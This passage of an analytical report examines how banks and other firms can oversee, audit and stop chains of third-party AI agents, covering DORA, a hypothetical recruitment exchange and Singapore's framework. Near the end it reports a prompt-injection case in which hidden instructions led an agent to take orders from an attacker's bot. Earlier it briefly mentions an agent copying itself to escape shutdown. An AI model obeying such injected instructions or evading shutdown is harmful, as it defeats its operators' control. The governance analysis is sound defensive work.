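DORA's rules on suppliers apply to ICT services, which it defines as digital and data services that users receive "on an ongoing basis". If a bank's agent calls a remote agent only once, for four seconds, the bank can reasonably argue that it didn't receive an ongoing service.

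The definition can also be read the opposite way. It refers to services for "one or more internal or external users". A firm whose agent answers requests all day provides an ongoing service to its users in general, even if this bank called only once.

The two readings lead to the same conclusion when the bank has an account with the income-checking firm and calls its agent for every loan application. Each call takes seconds, but the service continues as long as the account is open.

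Financial outsourcing rules give different answers when a bank's lending agent uses public Agent Cards to pick a new income checker for each applicant. No single firm then provides the bank with an ongoing service, although outsiders check incomes for it all year. If these calls fell outside the rules, a bank could avoid the register and the audits by using suppliers it knows less well. A supervisor would probably reject that result and treat the income checks as one continuing service. The American guidance largely avoids the problem because it applies even without a lasting relationship or a contract.

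Even under the narrow reading, DORA would require the bank's own risk framework to cover the danger of calling unknown agents, because DORA's definition of ICT risk covers the use of network and information systems in general.

### Choosing a subcontractor in seconds

The subcontracting standard requires a "reasonable notice period" before a change, without setting a number of days. The period must give the bank time to assess how the change affects its risks and the supplier's ability to do the work. Suppose the contract sets 30 days. The income-checking firm's agent finds that its usual payslip-reading agent is offline, and five seconds later it hires another. The firm has now broken the contract and the bank may terminate it, but termination doesn't help an applicant whose payslip the new agent has already misread.

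The firms could shorten the notice period to a few seconds and let the bank's software answer after checking that the new subcontractor is in the EU and holds a security certificate. That might satisfy the standard's wording on notice. But the standard also requires an assessment of the subcontractor's operational and financial abilities, and of how its failure would affect the bank. A few seconds is hardly enough time for that assessment.

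Making the assessment earlier is more promising. Only material changes require notice. If the bank has already assessed three document-reading firms, and the contract lets the income-checking firm use any of them, switching between them is arguably not a material change. The AI Act similarly allows for changes that a provider planned in its original assessment.

### A list of approved agents

Banks are therefore likely to keep a list of approved remote agents. For each agent, the list could record its address, the firm that runs it, the model it uses, the key that signs its Agent Card, and the tasks and data the bank allows it. It could also name the permitted subcontractors and a person who can stop the agent at night. The bank's gateway would block calls to any agent not on the list.

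All firms on the list could accept the same terms, so the bank wouldn't have to negotiate each contract separately. DORA already requires firms to consider using standard clauses that public authorities have developed for specific services.

The list works well for the outage at 14:02 because the income-checking firm's agent goes to the second approved reader without anyone having to wait for permission.

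Long chains make the list much more work. If the bank approves five income-checking firms, each of them uses four readers, and each reader uses three suppliers, the bank has 5 + 20 + 60 = 85 firms to assess, assuming no overlap. At two working days per firm, that takes 170 days. If the bank forbids the readers to subcontract, it has only 25 firms to assess, which takes 50 days. The extra work gives banks a reason to keep chains short, and short chains are also easier to oversee.

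The list offers less protection against a supplier that ignores it. The bank's gateway handles only calls from the bank's own agent. If the income-checking firm's agent sends a payslip to an unlisted reader, the bank can't block the request. So the firm needs its own gateway with the same list, and the bank has to check now and then that it works.

The bank also approves a company, and that company's agent can change while its name and address stay the same. Suppose the document-reading firm installs a new version of its model from the same model company. The firm's subcontractors haven't changed, so the rule on notice may not apply. DORA separately requires the bank's direct supplier to report anything that might materially affect its ability to meet the agreed service levels. But if those levels cover only speed and availability, the supplier may not have to report that the new version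 reads documents less accurately.

The bank can close this gap by setting an accuracy target, such as no more than one wrong salary in 1,000 payslips. It can also require a new test before any change of model.

Approved agents that run on the same model can still fail together, so having three document-reading firms may protect the bank better against an outage than against misreadings. The bank can spot a shared model only if its list records which model each firm uses.

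### What an auditor can learn

A2A's opaque execution doesn't limit the audit rights in a contract. At the document-reading firm, an auditor could read the logs and the agent's instructions, find out which companies receive payslips, and check whether a person looks at implausible salaries. Under DORA, the bank must verify that auditors of complex technology have the right skills. For an agent, those would include knowing how language models fail.

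The auditor probably couldn't explain why the model turned 3,200 into 320. Testing is more useful for that kind of error. Suppose the auditor gives the agent 500 payslips with known salaries, and the agent misreads one payslip in 200 on average. The test should reveal two or three errors, but there is about an 8% chance (0.995^500) that it reveals none. With 1,000 payslips, that chance falls below 1%. The result applies only to the tested version of the agent and to payslips like those in the sample.

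Audits are also infrequent relative to how fast agents work. An agent that reads 10,000 payslips a day will read about 3.65 million between two yearly audits. An audit can therefore show whether a firm has sensible controls, but the firm has to rely on those controls to catch errors.

### Leaving a supplier and stopping its agent

DORA's exit rules mainly protect a bank against losing a service it needs. For critical functions, the contract must include a transition period during which the supplier keeps providing the service, so that the bank's customers don't suffer. But when an agent is misreading payslips, the bank needs to stop relying on it within minutes.

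The right to terminate is too slow to stop a running task, because it ends the whole contract and may require notice. The bank should negotiate a separate right to suspend the service immediately, before it has proved a breach. The bank's gateway can then block further answers from the income-checking firm's agent, and its lending software can hold every loan refusal that relied on earlier answers.

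An exit plan makes it easier to use that right. If the bank has no other way to confirm incomes, suspending the agent will halt all lending, and the person on duty will wait for strong evidence before doing it. If staff or a second approved agent can take over, she can suspend on a reasonable suspicion. To test the plan, the bank could switch the service off for an afternoon and see whether loan applications still go through.

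### Suppliers too large to negotiate with

The contractual approach works worst with companies that supply language models. If a model company counts as a subcontractor behind a critical function, the standard requires it to give the bank and its supervisor the same audit rights as the income-checking firm does. A large bank can probably persuade a document-reading firm to accept an inspection, but if that firm has 30 employees, it is unlikely to persuade a model company with many thousands of customers to let a bank's auditors in.

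DORA allows other forms of assurance when an inspection would affect the rights of a supplier's other clients. The model company might therefore offer a certificate or an independent auditor's report. These can cover its security reasonably well, but they contain little information about how its model reads payslips at a particular firm.

A strict bank could refuse any supplier that can't obtain full audit rights, or insist that the document-reading firm run an open model on its own servers. Under the 2023 American guidance, which is more flexible, a bank with little bargaining power should understand what it failed to obtain and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The guidance also suggests that banks can sometimes get better terms by negotiating as a group.

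Supervisors have more influence over a supplier than a single bank does. Under DORA, the European Supervisory Authorities can designate an ICT supplier as critical and oversee it directly. They must consider how far financial firms rely on the supplier through subcontractors, so they could designate a language model developer that has no contract with any bank. Their first list, in November 2025, named 19 companies. It included Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, which all sell access to language models, but no company whose main business is developing them.

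This oversight covers how well a supplier manages its technology risks as a whole. As a last resort, national authorities can make banks suspend their use of a critical supplier, but this would be a drastic response to one agent's mistakes and would come long after the refused loan.

### Using the model outside finance

Other industries could most easily copy the rule that makes one firm responsible for the whole chain. In the hiring chain, the employer would be responsible to the candidate for a falsely reported conviction, even if a screening firm it had never heard of made the mistake. The candidate would have one company to complain to, and the employer would have a reason to find out who was checking its candidates.

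One objection is that the employer would pay for errors it couldn't see or prevent. Banks face the same problem, and the usual answer is that they can choose shorter chains, buy insurance or recover the cost from suppliers. A small employer can't do all of this as easily. It might stop using outside agents, or it might ask the recruiting firm to accept the responsibility by contract if that firm handles many more vacancies and knows its suppliers better.

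It would cost an employer little to keep a register of its regular suppliers and a plan for replacing them. But no supervisor would ask to see the register, and the employer has no licence to lose over errors in it. A bank can also tell a reluctant supplier that the law forbids banks to sign without audit rights, whereas the recruiting firm can refuse an employer those rights and work for a less demanding one.

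## Shared frameworks and intermediaries that can stop several firms' agents

An employer that can't get audit rights from each supplier separately could join a shared system whose rules bind every member. To join a stock exchange or card network, for example, a broker or shop accepts the operator's power to suspend members. The operator of a similar system for agents could cut off a screening firm's agent even if the employer has no contract with that firm.

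### Three tiers of common rules

In their August 2026 report, Reid and colleagues, of the research organisation Gradient Institute, sort deployments by the least common governance that binds any two interacting agents. This gives three tiers:

- **Singular governance:** one organisation governs every agent and can change or stop any of them.
- **Federated governance:** several organisations accept common rules. An agreement sets out their obligations and who pays for damage, and shared infrastructure carries the messages and identifies the agents. The members can write the rules together, or a marketplace can set them.
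- **Open environments:** agents meet without any common authority, and firms can only adopt shared standards voluntarily.

Their main claim is that a single firm holds fewer of the controls at each successive tier. If the employer ran all three agents in the hiring chain, its staff could correct the screening agent themselves. Under common rules, they could stop only their own agent and would rely on the framework to stop the others. In an open environment, they could do little more than limit how much their agent may do and which agents it talks to.

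A firm can also move to a different tier without noticing. Reid and colleagues warn that a customer service agent built to serve people may start receiving requests from customers' agents, which the firm doesn't govern.

The tiers are better for sorting risks than for describing current practice. Several of the report's examples of federated governance still have people on one side, such as the suppliers who negotiate with Walmart's purchasing agents. The hiring chain doesn't fit neatly either, because a contract covers each hop but no common rules bind the employer and the screening firm.

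### Controls for the firm, the agreement and the infrastructure

For federated systems, Reid and colleagues divide the controls over four governance tasks roughly as follows.

| Task | The firm | The agreement | The infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing who did what | None listed | None listed | Shared identities and a tamper-evident log in which each firm signs its own part |
| Keeping agents within their authority | Human review of costly commitments, filters on outgoing data | A joint plan for data leaks | Confirmation of terms by both agents, and a waiting period before a deal takes effect |
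| Oversight | Review of its own agents, with power to stop them | Incident reports shared among members | Monitoring across all members' agents |
| Testing | Trials against simulated partners | Compulsory joint tests | A shared test environment |

The oversight row lists no shared way to stop several firms' agents. The report instead includes circuit breakers among the remedies for overused resources and unstable markets. An operator that can only monitor agents could see a fault but not interrupt the agent, so the members need to explicitly grant it the power to do so.

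In open environments, controls that depend on agreement between firms are unavailable because nobody can oblige anyone to join. A firm can still give its agents verifiable identities, cap their spending and number of copies, and test them against hostile partners. It can also make its agents attach a readable summary to messages in formats people can't follow, although the summary may not match the agent's actual reasoning. No party can enforce a shutdown across the whole environment. In an extreme case, an agent could copy itself and obtain its own computing power, but this would take a very capable model.

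### A recruitment exchange

Suppose employers, recruiting firms and screening firms set up a recruitment exchange. To join, a company proves its legal identity, registers its agents and names an overseer the exchange can reach at any hour. The company also promises to pass hiring work only to other members, and to make sure stopping one of its agents also stops any agents that agent has launched.

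The exchange has to admit companies rather than agents, or an expelled company could return under a new agent's name. Reid and colleagues report that security researchers traced more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for agents, to only about 17,000 people.

All messages between members pass through the exchange's gateway, which enforces a common format. A report of a conviction must include the date of birth from the court record, and the gateway holds the report if that date differs from the candidate's. This check would catch the original mistaken identity, which a circuit breaker would miss. But it fails if the screening agent fills in both fields with the candidate's date. A common format also can't guarantee that two firms mean the same thing by a field.

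The exchange can also detect patterns that no single client would. Suppose the screening agent with the faulty update splits its 240 checks an hour evenly among 20 recruiting firms. Each firm receives 12 reports an hour, and the fault raises the expected number showing a conviction from 0.24 to 1.2. Even without the fault, a firm has about a one-in-five chance of seeing at least one conviction in an hour, so a single conviction is no reason for alarm. Across all 20 firms, the exchange receives 24 reports an hour showing a conviction, when it would expect about five.

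It can then suspend the screening agent by refusing its messages. The agent may keep searching court records on its own server, but its reports no longer reach anyone on the exchange. The gateway notifies the recruiting firms' agents that it is holding the reports, so that they don't treat a missing report as a failed check. Meanwhile, staff at the exchange call the screening firm's overseer, who can stop the agent itself. Staff also use the common log to identify which firms received reports since the update, and ask those firms' overseers to hold any rejections.

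The operator should rarely halt the whole exchange. If members complete 10,000 tasks an hour, stopping everything to contain one agent's 240 checks would interrupt 9,760 other tasks. A full halt makes sense when the operator can't locate the fault, or when several screening agents fail at once because they share a model.

Restarting an agent also needs rules, because a suspended firm loses money every hour and will press to return. The exchange could require the repaired agent to pass a test that includes people with identical names. It could then give the agent a small share of the traffic, while a person reviews every conviction, before restoring full access. Recruiting firms would confirm that they had deleted the false reports.

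### Gateways, hosts and registries

Some intermediaries already hold part of the exchange's power. A gateway comes closest because it handles the messages themselves, but a company often runs one only for its own agents. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes the drug company MSD's approach. MSD is adding a layer to its AI gateway that enforces rules while agents run, and it won't enable its higher levels of autonomy until that layer is in place. By default, it also confines agents built into outside software to that software's own ecosystem. MSD is already using this power, but as a standing restriction on its own systems rather than an emergency stop for several firms.

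The operator of a cloud marketplace can see who offers an agent and who buys it. It can prevent new sales by removing the listing, but agents that customers have already installed may keep running. The cloud company that hosts an agent can go further by closing the customer's account, which stops everything the customer runs there. Amazon Web Services did this to the social network Parler in January 2021 because of violent posts. Parler was offline for about a month, then returned with another host. A host doesn't normally read its customers' data, so it has much less basis for judging a background check than public posts.

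An agent registry has access to Agent Cards but not to the work agents do. Removing a card hides the agent from new callers, but firms that have saved its address can still use it. Project NANDA, which began at MIT, is building a registry with many operators, so an agent that one operator removes might remain visible through another. Xiong and colleagues list validating Agent Cards at scale as an unsolved problem, and operators who can't distinguish false cards from genuine ones will have trouble deciding which to remove.

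Software registries have removed harmful packages, as PyPI did with the one from Anthropic's model. Removal prevents new downloads but doesn't delete the copies people already have.

### Payment networks and signed mandates

Payment networks can stop a purchase without knowing how the agent behind it works. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, adds signed statements called mandates. In an intent mandate, a person states what an agent may buy and under which conditions, such as a maximum price. In a cart mandate, the person approves the exact items and total. The card network and the bank receive a separate payment mandate, which shows that an agent was involved and whether the person was present.

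Suppose the hiring manager signs an intent mandate for background checks costing up to €400. If an agent orders 6,000 checks for €240,000, software can refuse the payment because it exceeds the mandate. But the payment network has no access to the candidate's file, and an agent can drop her from a list without making a payment. If the firms settle their bills monthly, the refusal comes weeks after the checks.

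An agent can also act on a mandate that the buyer has since changed. In a hypothetical example from Reid and colleagues, a buyer authorises $20,000 by mistake and corrects it to $10,000 during a negotiation that lasts several days. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above $10,000. They propose a second check just before the agent commits and a cooling-off period. A signed mandate needs the same second check, because its signature remains valid after the buyer changes her mind.

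Terminal 3, a data privacy company, uses a similar credential for its own payroll agent, according to a case study in IMDA's framework. The human resources director signs a credential that lists the records the agent may use and the most it may transfer that month, and secure hardware blocks anything outside those limits.

Mastercard's Agent Pay, which lets AI agents make card payments, started in Australia in January 2026. Reid and colleagues report that the shop, its bank and the cardholder's bank can each recognise that an agent made the purchase. A bank could therefore apply stricter limits to agents than to people. Banks already decline individual card payments, and card networks have used much broader powers, as when Visa and Mastercard suspended their operations in Russia in March 2022.

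### Singapore's framework

Singapore launched the IMDA framework on 22 January 2026. Compliance is voluntary, but Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* says organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. Version 1.5, from May 2026, draws on feedback from more than 60 companies and adds a section on risks from interacting agents.

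IMDA addresses individual organisations that deploy agents, including those that use another company's agents. It recommends giving every agent a unique identity tied to someone accountable, keeping all identities in a central system, and designing procedures to take a malfunctioning agent offline. The recruitment exchange's register would extend the same idea to several firms.

IMDA recommends that organisations agree contract terms with outside suppliers on security, performance and data protection, and ask for features such as logs of the agent's tool calls. If a supplier lacks these features, the organisation should consider another solution or give the agent less sensitive work. An employer could follow this advice with the recruiting firm, but would need that firm's help to apply it to the screening firm.

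The framework also describes X0PA, a recruitment software company that requires human approval at shortlisting and final selection and shows users the reasons for its agents' rankings. In the hiring chain, a checkpoint at shortlisting would help only if the reviewer could also see the candidates an agent had already removed. IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers overrule agents and how long they take to decide, since reviewers who rarely overrule agents or decide very quickly may be approving without thinking.

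Other guidance from 2026 includes *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, by the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, and a list of ten major risks published by the security organisation OWASP. Reid and colleagues recommend both, along with Singapore's framework, for governing single agents. They treat governing single agents as groundwork for managing interactions between firms.

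### Who answers for the chain

If the first calling firm is responsible for the whole chain, as a bank is for work it outsources, the person harmed has the simplest claim. But this rule often compensates people for harm without preventing it, because that firm may be unable to stop the agent at fault. The rule also works badly when a consumer's personal agent starts the chain, because an ordinary shopper can't supervise five companies.

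If each firm answers for its own step in the chain, responsibility lies with the people who know the agent and can switch it off. Reid and colleagues likewise want an identifiable party to answer for each agent. This arrangement deals poorly with harm that arises from the interaction between agents. Suppose the screening agent correctly reports a "possible match", and the recruiting agent, as instructed, drops anyone without a clean report. The candidate loses her chance at the job even though each firm can show that its agent worked as designed.

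A common operator can act on a pattern that no member sees, and it doesn't have to pass a request through every contract in the chain. However, it can't repair the agents, it knows less than the members about what their messages mean, and it has no power over non-members. Members may also check less carefully if they expect the operator to catch their errors.

Combining the three arrangements is better than relying on any one of them, because compensating the candidate, repairing an agent and interrupting messages are different jobs. On the recruitment exchange, the employer could compensate the candidate and recover the cost from the firm at fault. Each firm would have to stop and repair its own agent, and the exchange would be able to interrupt messages temporarily. For two firms that rarely work with anyone else, a good contract and a telephone number would be cheaper than an operator.

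### The price of a central stop

A company that can suspend agents can shut a business out of its market. An exchange that also sold background checks would profit from suspending a rival screening firm. Even a neutral operator may give in to outside pressure. Visa and Mastercard cut off donations to WikiLeaks in December 2010 without a court order, and Iceland's Supreme Court did not rule until 2013 that the local card processor, Valitor, had broken its contract.

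A suspended screening firm can't wait years for a ruling. The exchange could give the firm written reasons for any emergency suspension and let the suspension lapse after four hours unless an independent panel renews it. The exchange should also be barred from running agents that compete with its members' agents.

The gateway also exposes business secrets to its operator, including which suppliers each recruiting firm uses, how much work the firm has and which employers are hiring. If members encrypted the contents of what they send, the operator could still block a sender but could no longer count convictions or compare dates of birth. A compromise is to leave only the fields needed for those checks readable, though the exchange would still have to protect the sensitive personal data in them.

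If every message passes through one gateway, a fault there stops everybody. On 20 October 2025, a failure in one Amazon Web Services region disrupted apps and websites around the world for much of the day. IMDA advises denying an agent's action by default when the approval system fails or human supervisors are unreachable. That is sensible for rejections, but applying it to every message would stop all hiring. Members could keep a backup route for harmless messages, such as a request for a task's status, and hold everything else.

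The stop is a target, since someone who steals an administrator's login could halt every member's agents. Requiring two people to approve a full halt reduces this risk but adds delay. One person could still be allowed to suspend a single agent, since a mistake there does less damage.

Chains can also leave the shared system. A recruiting firm might use a cheaper screening firm outside the exchange to avoid the fee, or someone might trick the recruiting firm's agent into leaving. Reid and colleagues report that the security company Zenity Labs used hidden instructions to make an OpenClaw agent open a new chat connection and take orders from an attacker's bot on Telegram. They recommend letting agents connect only to approved services, which each member would have to enforce on its own systems.

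A screening firm may belong to two exchanges, even if it follows every rule. If one exchange suspends the firm's agent, false reports continue to reach clients through the other until that exchange's operator learns of the fault and acts. Reid and colleagues find that no standards body has brought operators together to agree on cross-platform halts, and that an operator's legal protection for halting an agent is unclear. A membership contract can protect an exchange from its own members' claims over a good-faith halt, but it doesn't bind the candidates or the other exchange's members.
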